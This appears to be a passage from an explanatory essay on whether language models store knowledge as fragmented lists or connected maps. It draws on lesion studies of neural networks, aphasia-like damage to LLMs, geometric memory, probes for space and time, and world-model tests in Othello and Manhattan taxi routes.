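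Plaut and Shallice (1993), in *Deep Dyslexia*, built a network that produces this pattern without such components. It learned to pronounce 40 four-letter words, half of them concrete, by way of their meanings. Units for letters fed ten intermediate units, which fed 98 units for features of meaning, such as "has legs". Ten clean-up units exchanged signals with the meaning units and pulled an approximate meaning towards an exact one. A similar arrangement turned the meaning into sounds. Every word passed through the same units, but the concrete words had more features, on the theory that their meanings are richer.

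Once the network could pronounce every word, Plaut and Shallice deleted connections at random, 50 times for each location and severity of damage. When they deleted a fifth of the connections from the letters to the intermediate units, the network read 53% of concrete words and 25% of abstract ones correctly. When they deleted 70% of the connections from the meaning units to the clean-up units, it read 28% of concrete words and 43% of abstract ones correctly. On average, the results even show the crossover that Shallice asks for.

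The pattern comes from how the network learned to use its parts. A concrete word activates many features, which together drive the clean-up units strongly, so the network comes to rely on those units for concrete words. An abstract word activates few features and leaves most clean-up units near the middle of their range, so it depends more on the direct path from letters to meaning. Losing connections in that path therefore impairs reading of abstract words more. When the clean-up units are severely damaged, concrete words are affected more because they need those units, while the direct path can still handle many abstract words.

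In 1995 Plaut analysed the network again and argued that it showed a double dissociation without modules. Malharin and her colleagues report that damage to each path typically produced a different deficit, but that random damage to either path could produce either one. A researcher who studied a single damaged copy, as neuropsychologists often study a single patient, might have drawn the wrong conclusion about which path mattered more for which words.

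Bullinaria thinks the disagreement is mostly about the word "module", since the two damaged locations do contribute differently to the two kinds of word. He also warns against small networks, in which one unit can matter so much that it acts as a separate component. In simulations he ran with Nick Chater, convincing double dissociations turned into single ones as the networks grew. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* attributes apparent double dissociations in another network to chance, because if researchers damage enough copies, a few at the tails of the bell curve will look selectively impaired.

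Malharin and her colleagues damaged 100 copies of a simpler network with no intermediate units. Deleting connections from letters to meaning usually hurt abstract words more, but at every level of damage some copies did worse on concrete words. Deleting connections among the meaning units almost always hurt concrete words more. Because the researchers counted any difference in either direction, some of the exceptions may reflect only chance variation among the copies.

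A reliable crossover is good evidence that two tasks do not draw on one common resource in the same way, but it does not show that each task has its own component, much less that the system stores two separate bodies of knowledge. Chater concludes that researchers have to judge each case on its merits. He points out that even a single dissociation can be informative if it conflicts with a specific model. For example, some patients can read familiar words but not made-up ones, a pattern that is hard to reproduce in some reading networks.

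This weaker inference is still useful here, because behaviour can reveal fragmentation even when it shows little about how the system is built.

### Where the comparison with language models is weak

Mrs. T had once known what an assassination is, but a language model that fails a question may never have learned what it needed, so its failure can't show that it has lost a component. Adults with Williams syndrome are a closer parallel, because they seem never to have built a theory of life. But developmental cases are harder to interpret, since a mind that develops unusually may be organised differently throughout. In *Commentary on Thomas*, a reply to an article on developmental disorders, McClelland and Lupyan agree that researchers should not apply the standard logic to these disorders uncritically, and they extend the warning to all other disorders. It is also harder to assume that all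 language models share the same components, as healthy people are assumed to, because developers build and train their models in different ways.

A model's failure can also depend on wording. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) describes a 53-year-old shopkeeper whose behaviour had changed, who had trouble finding words, and who denied having hallucinations. Eight of 11 models gave the right diagnosis when the case was in clinical language, but only two did when the same findings were in either of two versions written in a patient's voice. The most common answer to those versions was Lewy body dementia, a disease for which hallucinations are a key sign. When the models first restated the account as a clinical case, eight got one version right and five the other. Most of these models evidently had the medical knowledge but did not apply it to ordinary speech. Testing with only one kind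 of wording would have either missed this problem or made it look like a lack of knowledge.

Tests made for patients also assume a human pattern of abilities. Asking what happens when someone dies exposed a gap in people with Williams syndrome. A language model could give the adult answer from memory because it has processed so much writing about biology. A model can also fail a test that most people pass. Scimex's *Almost all leading AI chatbots show signs of early dementia* reports on a study in which several chatbots, all now old, took a screening test where 26 out of 30 counts as normal. Gemini 1.0 scored 16, and the chatbots did worst on visual and empathy tasks. Yet Gemini 1.0 could write a fluent essay on almost any subject, which few people with that score could do.

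### Disabling parts of a language model

Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and colleagues distinguish formal linguistic competence, which is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, from functional competence, which is the ability to understand and use language in the world. They base this distinction on evidence that the two rely on different mechanisms in the human brain. According to the abstract of a 2023 talk, *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models*, models had by then essentially mastered formal competence but still lagged in many aspects of functional competence, such as arithmetic.

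The models showed only a single dissociation, so functional tasks may simply have been harder to learn from text. The example is also dated, since models now help to prove famous conjectures. According to the abstract, the distinction is also much less clear for general knowledge of the world. For example, knowing that "soup" is likely to follow "the cook heated the" involves knowledge of both words and kitchens.

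Researchers have applied the method more directly by disabling parts of language models. They can test the same network before and after the damage and repeat the experiment as often as they like, which neuropsychologists can't do with patients. Several recent studies look for two classic language disorders in these models. *Bridging Brains and Models* (2025) contrasts Broca's aphasia, in which people speak with effort and poor grammar but understand well, with Wernicke's aphasia, in which they speak fluently but make little sense.

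In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026), researchers disabled up to 2% of a model's units, choosing those most associated with each type of aphasia. This lowered scores on a clinical aphasia test more than disabling the same number of units at random, so the amount of damage alone can't explain the drop. Language functions were more spread out in an ordinary model than in a "mixture-of-experts" model, which sends each token through only some of its subnetworks. However, the clinical test was poorly suited to the models, because they scored only 93.97 to 94.82 before any units were disabled, and a person who scores below 93.8 counts as having aphasia.

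*Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) compares damage to attention, which moves information between tokens, with damage to feed-forward layers, which process each token's information separately. Damage to the feed-forward layers produced vague or formulaic text that drifted from the prompt, and sometimes nothing but punctuation. Damage to attention produced different symptoms. The paper does not claim that the models have clinical aphasia.

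In *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026), researchers had models tell the story of Cinderella or explain how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. They then disabled attention heads, the parallel units that make up each attention layer. To classify the resulting text, they trained a classifier on transcripts from people with and without aphasia, and on "model scrambles", which are errors unlike human speech, such as stray brackets and repetitive loops.

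Their search disabled each head in turn and ranked the heads by how strongly the resulting text resembled a target disorder. It then disabled the top heads together, adding more until the classifier gave the target a probability above one half, and restored any that weren't needed. The search succeeded in 38 of 42 combinations of model, task and target, and the other four produced scrambled output. Human experts agreed with the classifier on about 90% of the damaged models' answers.

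This shows that damage can be selective, but not that models are naturally divided into parts that match clinical disorders, because the search was designed to find heads with that effect. The sets of heads for different disorders also overlapped considerably. As in Plaut's network, damage to parts that several functions share can still produce distinct deficits.

*Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (2026) uses data from stroke patients to predict which brain damage would cause errors like a language model's. The model's errors of meaning and errors of sound were matched to different brain pathways, as they are in people. According to the paper, this division may come from the patients' data rather than from the model.

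These studies are mainly about language and do not settle whether a model has joined its facts together. To test this with lesions, researchers would look for damage that leaves a model able to state two facts but unable to combine them. They would also look for damage that removes stored facts but leaves the model able to combine new ones given in a prompt.

### Diagnoses as analogies

Some writers compare undamaged language models to patients with brain disease. Discourse Depot's *Metaphor Audit* (2026) lists an April 2026 article by Minoru Matsui, *Large Language Models as Inadvertent Models of Dementia with Lewy Bodies*, which uses the disease to help explain AI hallucination. Such an analogy is useful only if it predicts something beyond the errors that inspired it.

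BMJ Best Practice's *Dementia with Lewy bodies* lists the key signs as fluctuations, visual hallucinations, motor symptoms and a disturbance of REM sleep. The motor and sleep symptoms have no counterpart in a language model. Fluctuations would mean that many of a model's abilities rise and fall together from one period to the next, even when the weights and questions stay the same. Visual hallucinations would mean that a model given images is especially prone to describing things that are not in them.

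People use both "hallucination" and "confabulation" for a chatbot's false statements, but the two words also lead to different predictions. De Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, describe hallucination as perceiving something that is not there, and confabulation as filling a gap in memory with an invented story. If models confabulate, their false statements should be concentrated in subjects they know little about, and adding the missing fact to the prompt should mostly eliminate them. If models hallucinate, the errors should often persist even when the prompt contains the fact. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, treat such terms as metaphors and argue for choosing them carefully.

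*Comparison of Large Language Model with Aphasia* (2025) found that the internal dynamics of four models resembled brain activity in receptive aphasia, a disorder of comprehension. If the models had the disorder, they should also understand language poorly while producing it fluently. Dementia generally implies decline from an earlier level, so a single low score would not show that a model has it. The same model would have to get worse over time, which is hard to reconcile with fixed weights.

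### Tests that the human cases suggest

The human cases are more useful as a source of tests than as diagnoses. A good test would use invented names and properties, so that the model can't rely on remembered answers, and would ask each question in several wordings. Researchers would also have to check that the model knows the separate facts. If it recalls each of two facts 90% of the time, and the failures are independent, it will recall both 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. If it then correctly answers about 81% of the questions that require both facts, combining them adds few errors. If it does no better than chance, its performance resembles that of the prefrontal patients.

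| Human case | What came apart | Test for a language model | Result that would count against fragmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with prefrontal damage | They could use one relation but not combine two | Put height comparisons between invented people in the prompt, and ask questions that require one, two or more of them | Accuracy falls little as the number of comparisons rises |
| Patients with hippocampal damage | They remembered pairs but failed to link items indirectly | Teach A–B and B–C in separate training documents, then ask how A relates to C | The model links A to C about as often as it recalls both pairs |
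| Adults with Williams syndrome | They knew many facts about animals but lacked a theory of life | Say that dogs have an invented organ and ask about people, then reverse the question and ask for reasons | Inferences work in both directions, and the reasons fit the answers |
| London taxi driver with hippocampal damage | He could follow main roads but got lost among smaller streets | Teach routes through an invented town, then close a street and ask for a detour | The detours work, and answers about distance and direction fit the same map |

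## Do networks store facts as a list or as a connected structure?

Suppose a language model learns from one document that A goes with B, and from another that B goes with C, and then correctly answers a question about A and C. It may have retrieved the two pairs one after the other when asked, like the metro passenger with the list. Or training may already have put A, B and C close together inside the network, as on the other passenger's map. The answer is the same in both cases, so researchers have to look inside the network to tell them apart. They often start with small networks trained only on invented facts.

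### Two ways to store a pair

Theories of how networks memorise facts mostly assume associative memory, which is a lookup table of pairs that occurred together. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative called geometric memory, in which the network stores facts as positions in a space, so that items it never saw together are still meaningfully related. Both kinds of memory give every pair of items a score, and the network turns the scores into probabilities for what comes next.

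In the simplest associative memory, the score of items u and v is

score(u, v) = Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v)

The code Φ(u) is a list of numbers that identifies u but carries no information about what u is paired with. That information is all in the matrix W, which is the sum of Φ(u)Φ(v)ᵀ over every pair (u, v) in the training data. Because the codes are nearly at right angles to one another, each term in the sum stores its own pair and barely interferes with the others.

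The simplest geometric memory has no matrix in the middle:

score(u, v) = Φ(u) · Φ(v)

The dot means we multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results, which gives a high score when two positions lie in the same direction. The positions themselves now have to hold the information about pairs.

Suppose a network learns only the four pairs of neighbours in two chains, a–b–c and x–y–z. If the network stores these pairs in a lookup table, a and b get a score of 1, but a and c get 0, the same as a and x. The scores therefore don't show that a is more closely connected to c than to x. To find that out, the network would have to look up a's neighbour and then that neighbour's neighbours.

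We can get positions from the same pairs by writing the first chain as a table, with a 1 for neighbours and a 0 for everything else:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| b | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| c | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Such a table breaks down into eigenvectors, which are patterns of values that keep their proportions when we multiply them by the table. A pattern's eigenvalue is the factor by which this multiplication scales it. The leading eigenvector here is (1/2, 1/√2, 1/2), with an eigenvalue of √2. To find how much it adds to the score of two items, we multiply their values in the eigenvector together and then by the eigenvalue. If the network keeps only the leading eigenvector of each chain, a and b score √2 × 1/2 × 1/√2 = 0.5, and a and c score √2 × 1/2 × 1/2 ≈ 0.35. a and x score 0, because each chain's eigenvector is zero for every item in the other chain.

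| Pair | Relation | Score from the lookup | Score from the leading eigenvectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | Neighbours | 1 | 0.5 |
| a and c | Two steps apart | 0 | 0.35 |
| a and x | Not connected | 0 | 0 |

No training example mentioned a and c together. Their link appears because the network has thrown something away. The chain has another eigenvector, (1/2, −1/√2, 1/2), with an eigenvalue of −√2, which adds 0.5 to the score of a and b and subtracts 0.35 from the score of a and c. Keeping it would restore the 1 and 0 of the lookup table exactly. (The third eigenvector has an eigenvalue of 0 and contributes nothing.)

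Dropping it halves the score of the real pair a–b, and b now scores higher with itself (0.71) than with either neighbour. a and c also end up in the same position, so this very simple geometry records which chain they belong to but not that they are at opposite ends. Noroozizadeh and colleagues describe retrieval from a geometric memory as approximate and suggest that it might lead a model to invent associations.

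### Finding a route among 50,000 nodes

Noroozizadeh and colleagues used a path-star graph to test which kind of memory a real network forms. The graph has a hub with thousands of separate arms of equal length. The network is given the last node on an arm and has to produce the whole path from the hub outwards. Most of the path is easy, because after the first node on the arm there is only one way to continue. The first step is hard because the hub has thousands of neighbours, and to choose the right one the network must somehow trace the arm back from its far end.

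The networks learned one fixed graph. Some training examples each contained only two adjacent nodes, and together these covered every link in the graph. Others gave complete routes for 75% of the arms. The researchers then tested the networks on the remaining arms, whose links had appeared in training only one at a time. On graphs of up to 50,000 nodes, the networks reached up to 100% accuracy on these unseen routes. With 10,000 arms, a random guess at the first step would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right.

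The researchers also trained networks on the first step alone, without feedback on the rest of the route, and accuracy again reached up to 100%. The networks therefore did not need the easy later steps to learn the hard first one. This is hard to explain if the network stores a lookup table, because it would have to learn to chain as many as ten lookups without feedback on the intermediate ones, and the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the length of the chain. The network failed when the researchers froze the codes, which prevented it from turning them into positions.

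The nodes' positions suggest how the networks choose the first step from the hub. The last node of an arm lay closer to the first node of the same arm than to the first nodes of other arms. If a network stores the graph this way, it can pick the neighbour of the hub closest to the destination, which takes one comparison instead of ten lookups.

The same kind of network fails when the graph is in its context. Bachmann and Nagarajan's earlier version of the task gives the network a new, small graph in each prompt, as a list of links with randomly assigned labels. The network learns to continue a route by copying the next link from the list. Copying works so well during training that the network learns nothing from the later steps about how to choose the first, so it picks an arm at random, even on tiny graphs. In this task, facts in a single prompt are harder to combine than facts from separate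 training examples. Because every prompt has a new graph, the network can't build up positions over many rounds of training. Neither version lets the network write out the route back from the destination before it answers, which would make the task much simpler.

The result also holds for Mamba, a different type of network from the transformers behind most language models. The researchers then tried a harder graph, in which every node branches in two, so the network must choose a branch at each step. Accuracy was well above chance but harder to achieve, especially when test routes did not overlap with any training route.

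### Why positions rather than a lookup?

Positions also formed in networks that learned only single links and never saw a route, so the need to find routes can't be the only reason they form. These networks could later learn the first step of a route from some of the arms and get it right on others.

The networks also had enough room for a lookup table. Their codes were about 400 numbers long, and an earlier theoretical result implies that one layer of that width can store roughly 400², or 160,000, pairs. When the researchers froze the codes on several small graphs and changed nothing else, the network learned all the links as a lookup table. When they let the codes change, the same setup produced positions. Positions still formed when the researchers switched off dropout and weight decay, two standard techniques that discourage memorisation.

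On the small graphs, positions were much harder to learn than a lookup table. Sufficiently wide networks could form a lookup table in two steps of training, while positions took about 100. Positions do not save much space either. A lookup table needs an entry for every link, and positions need several numbers for every node, so the two are similar in size when a graph has about as many links as nodes. The researchers estimate that the lookup table is at most twice as complex.

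They make more progress on what the geometry is. They studied a very simple network in the style of Node2Vec, a method for placing the nodes of a graph in a space. The network consists only of positions, so it can't hold an ordinary lookup table. After it had learned single links, its positions lined up with the leading eigenvectors of the graph (strictly, of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix that also takes account of how many neighbours each node has). Repeatedly multiplying a table of links by itself counts the routes of two steps, then three, and so on. As the routes get longer, the leading eigenvectors increasingly determine the result, which is why they carry information about distant nodes.

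Earlier theories could explain a preference for leading eigenvectors only by assuming some pressure, such as too few dimensions to hold the rest. The network in this experiment had 100 dimensions, more than the graph had nodes, and no penalty for using them all, yet it still used only a few leading eigenvectors. The larger networks formed similar but less tidy positions, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues conjecture that some associative memory is mixed in. However, the network in this experiment can't form a lookup table, so its results don't explain why a network that can form one would learn positions instead. Noroozizadeh and colleagues call this the memorization puzzle and leave it open.

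The experiments have other limits. The networks were small to medium in size and learned arbitrary symbols from scratch. On the large graphs, they needed to see each link in both directions because language models often fail to infer "B–A" from "A–B", which is called the reversal curse. In natural language, the same fact can appear in many wordings and a name may span several tokens, and models have had mixed results answering two-step questions without writing out their reasoning. The path-star result proves that a network can join separately learned facts as it stores them, even when training doesn't reward it for doing so, but it doesn't show how much this happens in a model trained on internet text.

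### A map from distances and directions

In *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?*, Xia, Chen and colleagues (2025) used text somewhat closer to ordinary language. They scattered 1,024 invented places over a map of 100 by 100 kilometres and wrote sentences that gave the distance and compass direction from one place to another. They then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small pretrained language model, further on these sentences, which never gave a place's coordinates. They varied the share of pairs used for training and tested the model on the rest.

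| Share of pairs in training | Error in distance | Error in direction | Average error of coordinates read by a probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.11% | 0.79% | 1.18 km |
| 60% | 0.85% | 3.67% | 1.26 km |
| 40% | 2.63% | 5.36% | 2.13 km |

The last column comes from a probe that the researchers trained on the model's internal activity for 90% of the places and tested on the others. Before the model had learned about the map, the same kind of probe was off by 39 kilometres on average. The probe was nonlinear, so it might have worked out some of the locations itself, but a linear one still came within 5 kilometres in the model that had seen 80% of the pairs. Distances between the model's internal representations of places also closely tracked distances on the map.

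Even the smallest share of pairs, 40%, contains far more information than the map requires. The distance and direction from one place to each of the other 1,023 would be enough to fix every location. There are about 520,000 possible pairs, so if the researchers drew on all of them, 40% would be about 200 times as many as needed. The experiment shows that a language model can combine many overlapping descriptions into one layout, but not whether it could do so from the few mentions that most real facts get.

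The model could also use the layout for a new task. After some more training on examples, it judged whether a place lay inside a circle around another place or inside a triangle formed by three others. It was right about 97% of the time for places that had not appeared in those examples.

The researchers also trained a copy of the model only on questions and answers, and adjusted its weights only for errors in the answers. This copy was even more accurate, with errors on unseen pairs of 0.003% in distance and 0.025% in direction, yet the probe's estimates of places' coordinates were off by 23 kilometres. Xia and colleagues conclude that a model doesn't strictly need well-organised positions for single places to predict how two unseen places relate. The model must be storing the information somehow, perhaps in a form this probe could not detect or at a point in the network the researchers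 did not examine. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a model has not joined its facts together.

In the second part of the experiment, the researchers added a grid of roads with different speeds to the map and trained the model on descriptions of the fastest routes. For 200 of the places, the training data included routes to or from other places but no routes between any two of the 200. The model gave exactly the right route between two of these places 84% of the time.

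A harder test left the 200 places out of the routes, so the model could learn about them only from the sentences about distance and direction. None of its routes was exactly correct, but on average they started within about 5 kilometres of the right place, and they led in roughly the right direction. Routes from a model that had skipped the first part started 49 kilometres off and showed almost no tendency to head the right way. The model had partly combined what it learned about the places' locations with what it learned about the roads.

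The researchers also took routes that the model had got right, changed one step, as a detour might, and let the model continue from there.

| Change to the route | Next road correct | Average distance from the destination at the end |
|---|---|---|
| A different road | 12% | 27 km |
| A different distance on the same road | 59% | 20 km |
| The opposite direction | 44% | 56 km |

These errors are large for a map 100 kilometres wide. The model recovered better at junctions where many training routes had turned, and best when the change left it on the same fast road. The London taxi driver with hippocampal damage also depended on main roads.

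A probe could still read the model's current location during ordinary navigation to within about 3 kilometres. But the roads on this map are one kilometre apart, so an error that large can confuse one street with another. If the model's own estimate of its location is no more precise than the probe's reading, it would be good enough to judge distances and directions but not to choose the next road.

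### Places and dates in pretrained models

These networks learned invented facts under controlled conditions. The best-known evidence from ordinary pretrained models comes from Gurnee and Tegmark's *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023). They ran the names of 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures through the Llama-2 models and trained linear probes to predict latitude, longitude and year of death from the models' internal activity. They report the results as R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for. A perfect probe scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0.

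In the largest model, R² was 0.91 for places and 0.84 for years of death. Larger models did better than smaller ones, but more powerful probes did hardly any better. For places within New York City, R² was only 0.36. The results largely held across kinds of place. For example, a probe could locate natural landmarks without having been trained on any. Gurnee and Tegmark called these representations "basic ingredients" of a world model, but said they do not amount to one.

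They also pointed out how their result could mislead. Suppose the model contains only a separate marker for each country, such as "is in France" or "is in Peru", and nothing about how the countries are arranged. A probe could learn each country's coordinates during its own training and match them to the marker. It would then put every place in the middle of its country, and the result would look like a map even though the countries' positions came from the probe rather than the model.

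To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left one country at a time out of the probe's training. On a measure where chance is 0.5, the error for the largest model rose from 0.07 to 0.16. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the others but in the wrong absolute position. They considered this weak evidence that the model itself contains the layout, since the model might also have markers for larger regions. In a separate experiment, fixing the activity of a single neuron in the smallest model changed the decade the model gave for a song, a film and a book.

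### Is the map already in the words?

Researchers have known since at least 2009 that they can recover the rough relative positions of cities by analyzing which words occur together in text. (A later study did the same for Middle-earth using *The Lord of the Rings*.) Gurnee and Tegmark cited this work but considered it limited because it covered only a few hundred cities and found fairly weak correlations. They did not try a word co-occurrence method on their own data.

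Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, did so using static word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it. He represented each name by averaging the vectors of its words, so no network processed the name. He also tried entity vectors, which come from Wikipedia and each represent a particular place or person, so two towns with the same name have separate vectors. The table gives his results for the names that have an entity vector, alongside results for two language models.

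| What the probe reads | R² for latitude / longitude | Median error for places | R² for year of death | Median error for deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Entity vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

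Much of what looked like a map in the language models is therefore available from word associations alone. Barenholtz traces some of it to particular words. The names of places further east are closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and those further west are closer to words like "ucla" and "purdue". A probe can combine many of these associations into a rough coordinate. Entity vectors match Pythia on R² for places, but their typical error is twice as large, so R² understates the difference between them.

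Most of the language models' advantage came from putting places in the right country and people in the right century. Always guessing the average position for a place's country would give an R² of 0.96, better than any of the models. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true positions in Llama-2-7B was only 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude, though for averaged word vectors it was close to zero. This pattern looks a lot like the effect of the country markers that Gurnee and Tegmark worried about.

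But one of Barenholtz's controls suggests that there is also a finer arrangement within countries. He removed from Llama-2's activity everything that a linear method could predict from the country, then trained a new probe on what was left. The correlations within countries rose to about 0.55. An ordinary probe presumably gains so much accuracy from getting the country right that it misses the arrangement within it. Part of this arrangement was also in the word vectors, but most of it remained when he removed their contribution too.

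When Barenholtz left out whole continents instead of countries, every method did worse than always guessing the average position. When he left out whole periods of history, the language models did slightly better than guessing the average, and the word vectors did slightly worse. He argues that accurate probes can't settle whether language models have world models, and that researchers should always report how well word vectors do on the same items. The largest model he tested was a small one from 2023, and he accepts that bigger models may do better on the missing continents.

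### How word statistics produce a map

It is tempting to treat "word statistics" and "a map" as rival explanations. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, show how the statistics can produce the map. They start from the observation that how often two months appear near each other in text depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. April goes with May about as much as October goes with November. In symbols,

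P(i, j) = P(i) P(j) C(distance between i and j)

where P(i) is how often word i occurs, P(i, j) is how often i and j occur together, and C is a function of distance only. If C is 1, the words occur together exactly as often as chance would predict.

Karkada and colleagues prove that when text has this property, word vectors form waves. The leading eigenvectors of the co-occurrence table vary slowly along the calendar, and the first two place the months on a circle. Historical years, which do not repeat, form an open curve, and the 48 contiguous US states form roughly a curved sheet. They found similar shapes in word vectors and in the internal activity of large language models. In the chain a–b–c, too, reducing a table of pairs to its leading eigenvectors put items in positions that reflect the whole structure.

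Their next experiment bears directly on whether separate facts get joined. They deleted every entry for a pair of months from the co-occurrence table for English Wikipedia. The months' vectors still formed a circle in the right order. (They left out "May", which has other meanings.) The order survived because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more with December than with August, and "beach" more with August, so the rest of the vocabulary is enough to recover how the months relate. Words with no connection to the seasons, such as "one" to "seventeen", did not help.

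If places lie on a curved sheet, the failure with whole continents is weaker evidence that the model lacks a map. A linear probe trained on only part of the sheet would extrapolate in a straight line and miss the rest, even if the model had the entire map. Nobody has yet shown that this possible explanation accounts for Barenholtz's result.

But space and time are probably the most favourable cases. Thousands of words carry some information about place or time, and spatial and temporal relations change smoothly, so leading eigenvectors capture them well. Most facts have neither advantage. Few other words indicate who someone's mother was or which company bought another, and knowing a hundred such facts is little help in guessing the next. A model could therefore have an excellent map of the world and still store much of its other knowledge as a list.

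*From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a related distinction between recovering descriptions of places in the training data and predicting descriptions of regions outside it. The researchers gave a language model location information as extra tokens to help it generalise, and they recommend testing generalisation separately from memory.

Evidence on whether models rely on these layouts is mixed. *More than Correlation* (2023) reports that editing the spatial representations in two older models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, changed their answers about which country a city is in. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026), a study of spatial reasoning, recovered some of the relevant information from the activity of language models, with R² of up to about 0.4. But it describes this information as "conditional, fragmented, and weakly integrated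 into decision-making". The information appeared when a task's format and wording encouraged it, and it did not last or carry over between tasks.

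## Do networks use the maps they contain?

A successful probe shows that a network contains certain information, but not whether the network uses it. Researchers have studied this question most closely in networks that learn board games or street directions, where they know the true position after every move and can check each prediction against it.

### Editing an Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black or white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as E3 or F4, with no description of the board or the rules. On new games, the network's top prediction was illegal only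 0.01% of the time. Memory for whole games can't explain this, because a network trained without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

A nonlinear probe identified from the network's activity whether each square was empty, black or white, with an error rate as low as 1.7%. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time. The nonlinear probe may therefore have computed the board itself rather than reading it from the network. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises this common concern about nonlinear probes in discussing the experiment.

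To test whether the network used its map of the board, Li and colleagues edited that map. They gave the network part of a game, picked one square and adjusted the network's activity until the probe's reading of that square changed. Then they let the network finish its calculation and compared its most likely moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The network averaged 0.12 errors per position, against 2.68 without the edit. The edits worked just as well for boards that no legal game could produce, so the network can't have been recalling similar games.

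The effect of editing the board is stronger evidence than the probe's accuracy that the network uses the board. If the board were a by-product that no later layer used, a probe would read it just as accurately, but editing it would leave the moves unchanged. Random damage might also change the moves, but it would be very unlikely to produce exactly those the altered board allows.

The network stores the board in a simpler form than Li and colleagues had thought. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that it labels discs "mine" and "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is. A linear probe for these labels was right for up to 99.6% of squares, and the researchers could recolour a disc in the network's stored board by adding a list of numbers to its activity. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares Othello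 probes with predictions made from the moves without working out any flips, and concludes that the case for a world model is strongest for these labels.

The result holds for other networks too. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) trained seven language models on Othello and recovered the layout of the board from all of them. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) found a map of the board that could be edited in a network trained on records of real chess games. This network also estimated the players' skill, which helps to predict their moves. When Karvonen raised that estimate, the network won up to 2.6 times as often.

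Researchers disagree more about how the Othello network works out the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the usual account, in which the network first updates its board and then uses it to predict legal moves. But a group that tried to reverse-engineer the network in 2024 found evidence of many local rules. For example, when a player has just moved to A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4, one rule marks B4, C4 and D4 as that player's. This rule applies only to those squares and is sometimes wrong, in which case other rules correct the result in later layers. The group's best guess was that the network has a large collection of such rules and no general procedure for flipping discs.

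The network seems to have learned how a line of discs flips separately for different squares, whereas a person who learns it once can apply it anywhere on the board. Still, the rules all contribute to one record of the board, and the edits show that the network uses this record to predict moves. It doesn't always use the full record, though. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of a game, the network often works out the legal moves at an earlier layer than the full board. By then few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves, so a shortcut may be enough. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) found a much weaker link between board and moves in the networks it examined. Training the network to keep an accurate board as well as predict moves hardly reduced its illegal moves.

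### Learning Manhattan from taxi directions

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, looked for a world model in a network's behavior rather than its internal activity. For training data, they generated routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan, using a street map with 4,580 intersections. Each route gave the origin and destination, then a series of directions such as "N NW NE E", then an end token, without naming the intersections along the way. They trained separate networks on three kinds of route: the shortest routes, the shortest routes after random changes to imitate traffic, and random walks.

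All three networks did very well on the usual measures. Almost every turn they predicted was legal, and 96% to 99% of their complete routes between new pairs of intersections were valid. The network trained on the shortest routes found the shortest one 97% of the time. A linear probe could read the taxi's current intersection from each network at least 91% of the time.

Vafa and colleagues argue that such measures are too easy and illustrate this with a variant of Connect Four. Players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and a move is legal unless its column is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs deep, a program that ignores the board and picks columns at random will choose a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Two positions can also allow the same next moves and differ only in what is possible many moves later.

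They therefore devised a test that looks further ahead. If two routes lead to the same intersection and the taxi has the same destination, then any directions that can follow one route can also follow the other. In symbols, let q(s) be the situation at the end of route s, and L(s) the set of continuations that the network accepts after s. Then

if q(s₁) = q(s₂), then L(s₁) = L(s₂)

For this same-state test, the researchers picked two different routes of equal length to the same intersection. The network generated 30 continuations after the first route, and the pair passed only if the network also gave every step in them a probability above 1% after the second. The researchers also tested the networks with detours, replacing some of the turns a network chose with random legal ones.

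| Training routes | Same-state score (perfect = 1) | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 10% of turns replaced | Valid routes, 75% of turns replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 99% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 0.05 | 96% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 99% | 100% | 74% |

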